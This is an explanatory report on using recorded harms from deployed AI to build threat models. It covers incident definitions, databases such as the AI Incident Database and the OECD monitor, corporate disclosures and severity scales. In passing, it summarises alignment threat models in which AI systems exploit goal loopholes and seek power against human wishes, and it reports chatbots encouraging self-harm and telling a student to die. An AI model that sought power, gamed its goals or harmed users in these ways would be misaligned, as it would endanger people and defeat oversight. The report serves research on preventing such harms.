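# Current harms of deployed AI systems as a basis for threat modelling

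## Harm, incident and threat model: the basic terms

Threat modelling is the practice of working out in advance how a system could fail, whom the failure would hurt and what might prevent it. Computer security specialists developed it for ordinary software, and companies that build AI systems have since adopted it. These companies can draw on many real cases of harm from AI products in everyday use. Face-matching software has identified the wrong person, chat assistants have exposed private conversations, and people have received false answers about the news and their own health. One obstacle to turning these cases into plans for preventing similar harm is that the people who collect the cases and the people who write the plans often use the same few words in different senses.

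### What counts as an incident

Harm is damage to a person, a group, an organisation, property or the environment, including the loss of rights, money, privacy or health. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment.

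Some harms appear under unexpected headings on that list. Psychological injury comes under health, financial loss under property, and damage to a person's reputation under rights, along with hate speech and disinformation. Harm can also occur before a system is released to the public, since a developer may infringe copyright by training a model on proprietary material.

In the same scheme, a hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident but has not yet done so. Perset and Aranda classify near misses (events that almost caused harm) as hazards.

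The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, uses a broader definition. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system played a part, so the harm does not have to be proven or even to have occurred. An event counts as near harm only if something independent of the system prevented the harm. A robot's dangerous movement is near harm if a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the abnormal movement and shuts itself down, because that safeguard is built into the system.

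A hypothetical event shows how the two schemes differ. A man asks the chat assistant on a pharmacy chain's website how much of his heart medicine to take, and it gives ten times the correct dose. He has the tablets in his hand when his daughter reads the answer and stops him.

| How the event ends | OECD definition | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|
| The daughter stops him | Hazard (a near miss) | Incident (near harm) |
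| A filter in the software blocks the answer before he sees it | Hazard | Usually not an incident; possibly an "issue", the database's term for harm yet to occur |
| He takes the tablets and falls ill | Incident | Incident |

In a fourth ending, a pharmacist whom the chain pays to review the assistant's answers catches the mistake. This case is harder to classify because Atherton and McGregor count human operators and organisational workflows as possible parts of an AI system. Under their wording, the pharmacist could be either someone outside the system who intervened or one of its built-in safeguards.

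The disagreement extends beyond these two bodies. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses a working definition that includes near misses, and notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, still listed the boundary between incident and near miss as unsettled. They found that most policy-oriented definitions require realised harm, including that of the "serious incident" that triggers reporting duties under the EU's AI Act. Several public collections also include events that could have caused harm but did not. Anyone comparing totals from two sources therefore has to check what each one counts.

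The OECD's classification is more useful for planning because it reserves "incident" for harm that has occurred and lets "near miss" keep its ordinary meaning. Near misses are still worth recording separately, since they show which protection worked and how close it came to failing.

### Two meanings of "threat model"

In computer security, a threat model is a working document about one system. MDN's *Threat modeling*, a guide on Mozilla's reference site for web developers, describes it as a record of assets (what needs protecting), potential adversaries (who might attack) and vulnerabilities (where the weak spots are). In the guide's example of a house, the burglar is the threat, an unlocked window is the vulnerability, climbing through it is the attack, and a strong deadbolt is a mitigation. Risk combines how likely an event is with how severe its consequences would be, so announcing a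 holiday in public raises it.

Threat modelling follows four questions: what are we building, what can go wrong, what are we going to do about it, and did we do a good enough job? Web standards developers answer the first question with a diagram. The *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026) from W3C, the consortium that sets those standards, treats the diagram as what separates threat modelling from general risk analysis. In a threat model, every threat is attached to a component of a particular system.

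For the question of what can go wrong, analysts often work through a checklist. The best known is STRIDE, which Microsoft developed. Its six letters stand for six kinds of threat:

- **Spoofing:** making a false claim of identity.
- **Tampering:** changing data or systems without authorisation.
- **Repudiation:** doing something and then denying it.
- **Information disclosure:** leaking sensitive data to people with no right to see it.
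- **Denial of service:** crashing or overloading a system so that others cannot use it.
- **Elevation of privilege:** gaining more access than the rules allow.

Researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, developed a counterpart for privacy. MDN's *Threat modeling frameworks and tools* sets out both lists. The privacy one is LINDDUN:

- **Linking:** connecting separate data or actions to the same person or group.
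- **Identifying:** learning who someone is.
- **Non-repudiation:** tying a person to an action so firmly that they cannot deny it.
- **Detecting:** working out that someone is involved, even without reading any of their data.
- **Data disclosure:** collecting, storing, using or sharing more personal data than necessary.
- **Unawareness:** failing to inform people about the use of their data, or to give them a say in it.
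- **Non-compliance:** departing from law, standards or good practice.

On the security list, the threat is that someone can deny an action, while on the privacy list it is that they cannot. A bank, for example, wants proof that a customer made a transfer. Open University's *Privacy Threat Modeling Frameworks* describes a woman who searches for abortion clinics where abortion is illegal, and for her the threat is that she cannot deny having made the search. The lists differ because a security analyst defends the system and its data, while a privacy analyst defends the people whom the data describe.

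Researchers who study the long-term dangers of AI use "threat model" differently. The *Threat Models (AI)* page on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for that field, defines it as "a story of how a particular risk (e.g. AI) plays out". In *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Rohin Shah divides this story into a development model and a risk model. The development model explains how people arrive at AGI (artificial general intelligence, by which he loosely means a powerful AI system). The risk model explains how that AGI leads to an existential catastrophe. He thinks the development model matters because without it a proposed solution may not apply to any real system.

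The results look very different from a STRIDE table, and many are essays, such as Paul Christiano's "What failure looks like". *Threat Model Literature Review*, a survey by safety researchers at DeepMind, sorts such accounts by technical cause and outcome. One category covers accounts in which AI systems learn the wrong goal or exploit loopholes in the goal they were given, and end up seeking power against human wishes. The reviewers judged each account by how well it helped them choose research projects, which is a different task from deciding whether to release a feature.

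A security analyst starts from one system and looks for all the ways to break it, whereas a safety researcher usually starts from one terrible outcome and looks for a plausible route to it, often through a system that nobody has built. Threat modelling for deployed products needs elements of both approaches. An analyst can diagram the existing system, but a category label such as "tampering" explains little about how a patient received the wrong number of tablets. A threat model that serves both purposes is a structured account of what could go wrong with a system, who or what could cause it, who would be affected, and what the consequences would be. Each entry is a scenario, a specific path from a cause, through a failure, to a harm.

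### Harms without an attacker

The pharmacy case fits the security meaning poorly. The man asked an honest question and got a wrong answer, and nobody forged an identity, altered a record or broke into anything. None of STRIDE's six categories covers this case, and neither does LINDDUN, since no personal data was exposed.

Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* illustrates how strongly threat modelling assumes an attacker. It advises teams to practise "thinking like an attacker" and lists four parts of a well-written threat: the actor who exploits the vulnerability, the conditions the actor needs, what the actor does, and the consequences for assets and users. An analyst describing the wrong dose in this form would have to leave half of the parts blank.

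Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* tells teams to plan for accidental misuse as well as adversaries. Accidental misuse can happen when people overestimate what an assistant knows, apply its answers outside the setting it was designed for, or accept errors because the product makes them hard to spot. The guidance also covers biased outputs and persuasive wrong answers, and it puts user safety first in its list of assets.

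The other difficulty is that the person harmed may never have used the product. A passer-by whose face police scan and compare with a watchlist has no account and has agreed to no terms. A job applicant may not know that software ranked the applications. MDN's guide tells developers to list stakeholders, but its examples for a blog are visitors, registered users, disabled users and the blog's administrators, all of whom use or run the site. W3C recommends a separate set of questions about "non-user stakeholders", including how the technology could harm them.

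The security tradition has some room for harms that involve no outside attacker. The Open University's guide treats a company that records its users' location around the clock without needing to as the threat actor, however secure its servers. W3C allows "adversary" to cover a danger with no person behind it, and quotes the idea that "anthropomorphizing these threats" helps an analyst consider their motivations. This seems unhelpful for AI errors. A misplaced decimal point has no motivation, and an analyst who looks for one may overlook the missing dose check. It is simpler to ask for a cause and make naming an attacker optional.

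### The scenario template

A scenario that can hold both attacks and accidents needs seven fields. Here they are for the pharmacy assistant, with invented figures:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Chat assistant on a pharmacy chain's website |
| Cause | Error: the assistant misplaces a decimal point from the medicine's leaflet |
| Failure | It states ten times the correct dose, with no warning |
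| Safeguard that should have stopped it | A check of every stated dose against the leaflet's maximum; the chain never installed one |
| Person harmed | The patient, who may not be the person typing |
| Severity | Death or lasting injury at worst |
| Likelihood | One wrong dose in 200,000 answers about doses |

There are four kinds of cause. An error is a mistake by the system or by a person, with no ill intent. Misuse means that someone uses a working system to do harm, as a fraudster does with a cloned voice. In an attack, someone exploits a weakness to make the system act against its owner or users. A design choice is the cause when the system works as its makers intended but still causes harm, as with the needless location tracking. The kinds overlap, and some scenarios involve two of them.

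The safeguard field is the most directly actionable for a team. It lists a protection to repair, or is blank if nobody had thought of one.

Likelihood means little without exposure, the number of people or decisions that a system touches. If the assistant gets one dose in 200,000 wrong and answers 40,000 questions about doses a day, it gives a wrong answer every five days on average, or about 73 a year. Some patients will notice the error, so not every wrong answer will hurt someone, but the problem is not remote. Microsoft makes the same point about products at global scale, where a one-in-a-million behaviour may occur thousands of times a day. It concludes that teams should rank risks by impact alone, not by impact multiplied by likelihood, and use likelihood to choose the response, with automatic controls for frequent failures and human review for rare, severe ones. However, the fault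 may lie less in the multiplication than in the unit. A planner who multiplies severity by expected cases per year, instead of by the chance per conversation, will not dismiss the pharmacy scenario.

### Recorded, alleged, or shown only in a test

A scenario based on a past event is subject to the same doubts as the event itself. A recorded harm is one that a court or regulator has found, the responsible organisation has admitted, or documents establish. An alleged harm rests on a claim not yet confirmed, such as one made in a pending lawsuit. A weakness shown only in a test is a failure that researchers caused deliberately and that hurt nobody.

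Readers cannot tell which of these a case is from its presence in a public database. The AI Incident Database publishes allegations without ruling on them, and OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* states that the organisation does not independently verify the news reports it lists. The wording of an entry is more informative. Atherton and McGregor instruct editors to write "allegedly" or "reportedly" for a claim in a pending suit, and to state a formal finding by a court or regulator without these qualifiers. If a company admits an event but disputes that it caused harm, editors state the event as fact and qualify the rest. If a case is settled without an admission, editors still describe the wrongdoing as alleged.

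Most test results are not counted as incidents. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) report in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* that within two years of the database's launch, it had a backlog of submissions that described a risk but no event. The "issue" category covers these submissions. Whether an error counts as an incident depends on its consequences, not on how bad it looks. A court case invented by a legal research tool is normally a product error or an issue if a lawyer catches it in a private draft, but it is an incident if it appears in a document filed with a court.

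The grades support different parts of a scenario. A recorded harm shows that the whole path is possible, including the step at which the safeguard failed or was missing. A test usually shows only the failure, not whether anyone would have believed the wrong dose and swallowed it. But researchers know how many times they ran their test, so they can report a failure rate, whereas a news story about one poisoned patient doesn't show how many others got the right answer. An allegation can provide every entry in the template, but any of them may later prove false, so a careful planner marks the entries that depend on allegations.

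## Incident databases: how harms enter the record

Planners who want recorded harms usually begin with three public collections: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. All three rely mainly on news reports, but people choose the events in the first two and software chooses them in the third. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) compared the AI Incident Database, which then held 1,460 incidents, with the OECD monitor, which held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

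### From a news story to a database entry

Compilers built the AI Incident Database's early collection by searching Google and reading the promising links on the first three pages of results. An entry now starts when someone submits a source, usually a news article. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors pass on articles they happen to read, though some run keyword alerts or use translation software to follow foreign news.

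An editor saves the article as a "report" and then decides whether it supports an "incident", which is a separate record in the editors' own words. Atherton and McGregor give editors five questions:

- Is there a specific event?
- Can the editor identify an AI system?
- Did that system help to cause the harm?
- Was there harm, or a credible near harm?
- Is the evidence adequate?

The third question editors ask is whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. This excludes some cases that seem to belong in the database. If a company collects employee data for an AI project and the data leak through ordinary access controls, editors exclude the case because no AI component caused the leak. They also exclude a chatbot outage that annoys thousands of users, unless someone documents a more serious consequence.

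The editor then searches for an existing record of the same event and, if there is one, attaches the new report to it. In the guide's example, a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, so the editor adds the regulator's notice to the original record. A separate event that involves the same system, a similar cause and a similar harm can be recorded as a "variant" of a known incident. A coordinated disinformation campaign may count as one incident, but a well-documented episode within it can have its own record. Finally, the editor writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, and tags the developer, the deployer, the system and whoever was harmed.

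People also review submissions to the AIAAIC Repository, but it defines an incident differently. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, quote its definition as a "sudden known or unknown event" that becomes public as a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. An event must therefore become public to count, and few slow harms would qualify. The repository's records are also less precise about dates. In a comparison of fields in *Why We Need to Know More* (2022), the AI Incident Database has beginning and ending dates, while AIAAIC has only a year.

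The OECD's monitor has no submission step. As the OECD described the process in September 2025, it starts with Event Registry, a news platform that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups stories about the same happening into "events". The monitor then handles each event in five steps:

1. It retrieves events tagged with an AI concept, such as facial recognition or self-driving cars.
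2. A small language model (GPT-4o mini) discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one (GPT-4o) sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, using a summary of each.
3. The same models classify the individual articles, and the most common label wins. If two of an event's three articles describe only a hazard, an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard.
4. Another model (o3-mini) writes the title, the summary and labels such as harm type and country, working from three articles by highly ranked outlets.
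5. Software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether any of them belongs with the new event.

About 1,000 AI-related events enter this process each day. The OECD's page gives two different averages for how many incidents and hazards result, ten and thirty.

The monitor collects articles for only four days after an event, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as separate events. News of a lawsuit filed a year after an accident would therefore tend to create a second entry, whereas an editor at the AI Incident Database would add it to the original one.

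### Why the totals differ

Mengesha and colleagues searched two incident databases for US cases in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. The OECD's monitor returned 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles about the problem. The AI Incident Database returned 12 entries, of which six were individual cases and the rest were safety tests or composite stories. The monitor, with six times as many incidents, therefore held half as many distinct cases. This is only one topic, but the monitor's raw total is probably inflated to some extent too.

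Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, merged all three collections. They joined records that shared a link, then used a language model to drop OECD entries in which no harm had occurred or AI had played no part. They also used the model to judge which of the remaining records described the same incident. This left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026, of which 2,872 came from the two human-edited collections and 6,129 appeared only in the OECD's monitor.

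The true number of distinct events in the merged set is probably somewhat lower. Allmendinger and colleagues told the model to keep records apart when in doubt, because losing an incident to a wrong merge is worse than keeping a duplicate. They also compared most records only with others dated within 45 days, so an incident that returned to the news a year later could be counted twice.

### Labels for causes and harms

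Patterns are hard to find in a list of unlabelled events. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* has three labelling schemes, each for a different question.

The CSET taxonomy, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the harm in an incident, separating tangible harm (observable injury, loss or damage) from intangible harm, which often depends on social norms. The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy covers technical causes, including what the system was for, what technology it used and what went wrong inside it. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) reported in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that, of more than 750 incidents, annotators had applied the CSET taxonomy to 214 and the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy to 188.

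The third scheme comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks compiled from earlier frameworks. Its causal part classifies each harm by whether a human or an AI caused it, whether it was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment. Its domain part sorts harms into seven broad areas and 24 narrower types. A language model has applied both parts to every incident in the AI Incident Database.

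In December 2018, an automated machine in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. A CSET annotator would record a tangible harm to physical health. Under the MIT scheme, the cause would be an AI system acting unintentionally after deployment, and the risk type would be lack of capability or robustness. An annotator using the Goals, Methods, and Failures scheme would need to know why the machine hit the can. With only the official finding that it did so "accidentally", the annotator could suggest a technical failure but would have to mark it as "potential", not "known".

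That marking helps keep an analyst's guess from being treated as fact in a threat model. But the scheme is harder to apply to misuse of a working system, such as voice cloning for fraud, because there is no technical failure to record.

None of the three schemes does much to fill the safeguard field of a scenario. The nearest help comes from *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026), which classifies what organisations and others reportedly did after an incident, from restricting a product to denying the problem. It uses 9,705 database entries, with one news article for each. These responses suggest which protections people thought were missing, but they do not show that anyone installed those protections or that they worked.

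### Who gets hurt

Li and colleagues studied who is harmed by generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video), using 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. They left out the OECD's monitor because software compiles it and its definition is broader. Two of the researchers trained together on a random tenth of the cases, coded the rest independently and settled every disagreement by discussion. For each incident they recorded up to two harms, up to two groups of people affected and every contributing failure.

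Most of the incidents harmed someone who was not using the system. Typical victims were people whose faces appeared in fake pornography and companies that lost money to someone impersonating an executive. The most common failure was malicious use, which contributed to 198 of the 499 incidents. Hallucination, in which a model states something false as fact, contributed to 56 and was the most common failure when the victim was the user.

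An earlier analysis by Velázquez and colleagues reached the opposite result. In 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds, the person harmed was usually the one interacting with the system, and most harms were not malicious. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI. This is plausible, since a tool that fabricates a person's face or voice can easily harm someone who never used it. But Velázquez and colleagues used a language model to classify the incidents, so the two studies differ in method as well as subject.

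Press coverage may also skew the result towards non-users. Li and colleagues acknowledge that journalists may over-report sensational and easily understood cases such as deepfakes. A person who gets bad advice from a chatbot in private may never connect it with what happened next, and has little reason to tell a reporter if they do. The coders also recorded the worst plausible outcome when a report left the actual harm unclear. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have their dog put down, they assumed the decision was wrong.

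The finding still supports including non-users in a threat model, since malicious use against them is so common in the record, but it is not a reason to give users lower priority.

### What companies disclose

Companies' own disclosures are another possible source, besides newspapers. US-listed companies' filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, must describe the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether those filings had named the kinds of harm that the companies' AI systems later caused.

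They collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, assigned each incident one of the 24 MIT risk types and did the same for passages about AI in the filings. The researchers measured its reliability with Cohen's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Across all labels, the model scored 0.92 against a human coder on 100 incidents and 0.89 on 100 passages. A second model recoded a tenth of the incidents. The two models agreed closely on risk type (0.88 to 0.90) and less well on which organisation had deployed the system (0.66 to 0.84). Both models come from Anthropic and may make the same mistakes, so the comparison with the human coder is better evidence of reliability.

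Most of the 9,001 incidents involved no company that files with the regulator. For 1,901 there were filings from both before and after the event:

| | Risk type disclosed before the incident | Not disclosed before |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed at the next filing | 845 | 99 |
| Not disclosed at the next filing | 7 | 950 |

So in half of the cases, the company did not name the risk type either beforehand or in its next filing. Filings covered 67% of system failures, which include errors, unreliable behaviour and attacks on the AI itself. They covered only 2% of what the researchers call social system harms, such as disinformation, damage to the supply of reliable news, and concentration of power.

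Two incidents involving Google, both from November 2024, illustrate the gap. Its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and its parent company, Alphabet, had already warned of "harmful content" in its filings. Changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80%, and no filing mentioned that type of risk. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose a harm in their filings when someone can make them pay for it. The student could sue, but damage to a country's press is spread across a public with no obvious claim.

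The 2% figure depends partly on how finely the researchers divided the risks. When they repeated the comparison using MIT's seven broad domains, 58% of social system harms were still missing from the filings, down from 98%. The share fell because a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers now counted as a warning about damage to the news. The share of system failures missing from the filings stayed at 33%.

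On the other hand, the 67% is generous because it includes incidents covered only by general warnings, which are of little use to a threat modeller. In a sample of 94 incidents that the filings had covered, the main coder judged that the coverage of 43 rested on a general sentence, such as Microsoft's statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed".

Disclosure is becoming more common. The missing share of all incidents fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, though it hardly improved for social system harms. Companies still very rarely report actual events, and they were the source for only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%). Amazon's annual filings before and after the bear-repellent accident mentioned no AI harm. None of this shows that a company broke the law, since the accident may well have been too small to matter to Amazon's investors. With so few company reports, a planner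 who wants to know how a harm unfolded will usually have to rely on the press.

### Counts of reports, not of harms

The share of incidents in each category of a database is not a reliable measure of how often people suffer that harm. Under MIT's scheme, 43% of the 9,001 merged incidents involve malicious actors and misuse, and 13% involve AI system failures and limitations. In the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues could match to filings, the order reverses, with 8% for malicious actors and 30% for system failures. This is largely because reports of scams and deepfakes often name no organisation that provided or deployed the AI, so many are excluded for a reason unrelated to how often these harms occur.

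Trends over time also depend on what gets reported. In the MIT AI Risk Repository, fraud and targeted manipulation made up a growing share of reported incidents from 2021 to 2025, while the share attributed to poor capability or robustness fell. The number of capability and robustness failures may still have risen if reports of fraud grew faster. The repository notes that voluntary reporting biases the sample and describes the patterns as indicative. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* treats changes across its 14 themes as changes in media coverage.

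Mengesha and colleagues separate three quantities that a raw count combines: how readily people report a harm, how widely people use the system, and how often each use does damage. In their example of chatbot conversations about suicide or self-harm, matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025. They estimated, from figures published by OpenAI and from web traffic, that the number of such conversations Americans had rose from about 4 million to 12 million. The number in which the chatbot responded badly rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, so the rate of bad responses fell from roughly 60% to 33%. These estimates are rough and assume that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. If they are approximately right, then while entries rose sixfold, chatbots became safer per conversation but harmed more people overall.

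### How harms drop out

Mengesha and colleagues list six stages a harm must pass through to enter a database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise AI as a cause, make a record, and pass that record to someone who reports it. The database must then pick up the report and judge it to be in scope. Losses compound across the stages, so if half of all cases passed each one, only one in 64 would enter the database.

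News interest affects several of these stages at once. A shocking chatbot reply to an American user can spread online within hours and draw a public statement from the company. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No applicant can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone naming the problem. Language adds to the effect. So does voluntary submission, because a database that depends on a small group of regular contributors reflects what those people happen to read. The OECD's automated search doesn't depend on contributors, but it still finds only what news outlets publish.

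Some harms are invisible to the people who suffer them. Paeth and colleagues discuss a report that YouTube recommended videos alleging election fraud more often to viewers who already doubted the result. No viewer could have noticed this alone, because finding the pattern requires comparing recommendations across groups. Similarly, a job applicant rejected by a screening program cannot see how often it rejects people like her.

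Repeated events cause a different distortion, because one record can stand for many harms. An entry about a US investigation of Tesla's Autopilot covers more than a dozen fatal accidents. Another covers the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many children went into foster care, and the government resigned. In a simple count, that entry counts the same as one about Facebook's offensive translation of a birthday message for the King of Thailand. Editors group events because nobody could write a separate record for every misclassified face or mistranslated sentence. But the number of records then depends on how editors divided up events, and is a poor measure of how many people were hurt.

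### The case for a lower bound

Mengesha and colleagues accept these problems but still defend the databases. They argue that because so many incidents go unreported, even a database that counts some twice probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm. Their chatbot figures support this. Correction reduced the monitor's 77 entries for 2025 to three individual cases, but even 77 is far fewer than the estimated 4 million bad responses.

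The argument for treating a database's total as a minimum is weaker for rare and dramatic harms, where duplicates are common and fewer cases escape notice. A count of deaths, for example, could exceed the true figure if a database listed an accident, the resulting lawsuit and the settlement as separate incidents. Some allegations may also prove false. An analyst therefore has to remove the duplicates and set aside the unconfirmed cases before using the total as a minimum.

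Incident counts can't be used to rank harms, even if each count is a correct lower bound. Suppose a database holds 3,000 cases of AI-assisted fraud and 20 of unfair credit scoring. Unfair credit scoring could still harm more people, because a single model may assess millions of applicants, and those refused may never learn why.

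## Severity scales: how recorded harms are ranked

Incident counts don't measure severity, meaning how bad a harm is if it happens, so planners have to judge that as well. The AI Incident Tracker, run by the group behind the MIT AI Risk Repository, rates the severity of every event in the AI Incident Database. Analysts can use these ratings to rank incidents, but the ranking depends heavily on how they combine the ratings.

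### Thirteen categories, five levels

MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* describes a scale with 13 categories of harm. Each has the same five levels: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic.

Ten of the categories come from the CSET framework, which Hoffmann and Frase developed from a year of annotating about 100 incidents. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) left severity and how widely a harm spreads to later versions of the framework. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) added severity levels, with numerical criteria for some categories. The tracker has since added three categories: psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's ability to know what is true), and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

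MIT FutureTech, the research group that publishes the tracker, sets out criteria for the ten-category version. Five of the ten are shortened here:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy | Human and civil rights | Toxic or malicious content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most a contained breach of basic data | At most limited restrictions | At most moderately offensive |
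| 2 Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data of up to 1,000 people | Significant or severe restrictions on thousands | Highly offensive, or misinformation that harms thousands |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data of up to 1 million people | Major or widespread violations affecting thousands | Targeted harassment or incitement to violence |
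| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | More than 1 million people | Systematic violations affecting hundreds of thousands or more | Large coordinated attacks or mass radicalisation |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Total surveillance, or no privacy anywhere | Abolition of rights | Breakdown of society, or of truth and trust worldwide |

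The levels are broad. A breach that exposes 1,001 people gets the same privacy rating as one that exposes a million, and one death gets the same physical rating as 99. The money column also has a gap between levels 4 and 5, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither.

This version has no epistemic category, so a rater has to place false information under toxic content or democratic norms, and it fits awkwardly in both. Under toxic content, misinformation that harms thousands is level 2, and the next mention of truth is its worldwide breakdown at level 5. A false health answer shown to 20 million people has no obvious place between them. Under democratic norms, election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns count as "minor". With a separate epistemic category, a rater at least no longer has to treat a wrong answer as abuse or as an attack on democracy.

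### How the tracker assigns ratings

A language model rates the harms. In the version that Mylius described in April 2025, the software made two calls to Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, for each incident. In the first call, the model summarised the reports and identified the kinds of harm and risk involved. In the second, it rated the severity of each harm from that structured information alone, because the reports' commentary had contributed to wrong ratings. The software also stores a short justification for each decision, so a reader can see what led to an odd rating. The company Arcola AI now runs the process.

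*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) reproduces some of the results. For direct physical harm, the Amazon warehouse accident that sent 24 workers to hospital is rated 2, and a 2018 incident that harmed the passengers and crew of an airliner is rated 4.

Mylius estimated from spot checks that the tool's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points in about a fifth of incidents. That is a large error on this scale, because a two-point difference in financial loss is a factor of 10,000. Disagreement was more common in categories that depend on wording than in those with numbers. MIT now says that, in a study still to be published, the tool agrees with an expert consensus about as closely as two independent experts agree with each other.

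That comparison is reassuring only if experts agree, and they often do not. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) notes that curators at the AI Incident Database often rate the severity of the same incident differently because the reports are incomplete. Paeth and colleagues regard this kind of uncertainty as unavoidable. A planner should therefore treat a single rating as approximate and read its justification before relying on it.

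### One death or 40,000 small losses

Two invented incidents at the pharmacy chain illustrate the effect of combining the ratings. In the first, the patient takes ten times the correct dose and dies, and his family's direct costs stay below $10,000. In the second, the assistant wrongly tells 40,000 customers who write in Spanish that they do not qualify for a discount. Each overpays by $10, for a total of $400,000.

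On the ten-category scale, the overdose scores 3 for physical harm and 1 in the other nine categories. The lost discount scores 2 each for financial loss, harmful misinformation and differential treatment, and 1 in the other seven.

| Way of combining the ratings | Overdose | Lost discount | Ranked worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest rating | 3 | 2 | Overdose |
| Sum of all ten | 12 | 13 | Lost discount |
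| Average of all ten | 1.2 | 1.3 | Lost discount |
| Average of ratings above 1 | 3 | 2 | Overdose |

Most people would call the death worse, but two of the four methods do not rank it that way. The sum is sensitive to small changes. If the funeral pushed the family's costs past $10,000, the financial loss score would rise to 2 and the two incidents would tie. Sums also depend on how finely a scale's designers divide up harm, because one event can score in several overlapping categories.

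The tracker's preset search for the worst incidents sorts them by their highest rating, so an incident that caused a death ranks high even if most of its other ratings are 1. But this method ignores every rating below the highest. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tested rules for deciding which AI incidents need international attention, and encountered this problem in two of its ten real cases: the mass creation of sexualised images with the chatbot Grok, and psychological harm among chatbot users. Both scored 3 in several categories and 4 in none, and the scale offers no way to combine ratings across categories. The rules still marked both cases for escalation because the researchers judged the accumulated pattern to be severe, although the scale's written criteria did not produce that result.

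Another problem is that the financial criteria use the total loss across all the people affected, so 40,000 customers who lose $10 each get the same rating as one customer who loses $400,000. The single customer may lose a home, while the others will barely notice. A planner can avoid this problem by recording the number of people harmed and the harm to the worst-affected person alongside the rating for each scenario.

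### The trouble with averages

The tracker's levels are ordinal, so level 4 is worse than level 3, but the scale does not specify how much worse. Suppose one incident costs $5,000 (level 1) and another costs $200 billion (level 5). Their average level is 3, which corresponds to a loss of between $1 million and $100 million, but their average cost is about $100 billion.

Changing the labels shows the same fault. If the five levels had the values 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, their order would be unchanged, but the overdose would sum to 109 and the lost discount to 37. This reverses their ranking by sum, although nothing about either incident has changed. Even the highest-rating method assumes that levels match across categories when it compares a physical 3 with a financial 2, and Mylius explicitly does not claim that they do.

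Vei and colleagues designed AI Harmonics to rank types of harm without inventing numerical scores. They used incidents from the AIAAIC Repository and severity judgements from human annotators. For each type of harm, they plotted the rank of each severity level against the share of incidents at or below that level. Their measure, AIH, is the area under the resulting curve, and it is larger when more of the incidents lie towards the severe end. Political and physical harms had the highest AIH values.

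AIH does not depend on the labels, because it uses only their ranks. But the ranks are evenly spaced, so a step from severe to catastrophic adds exactly as much as a step from negligible to minor. On a scale from 0 to 5, the area comes to:

AIH = (average rating + 0.5) ÷ 6

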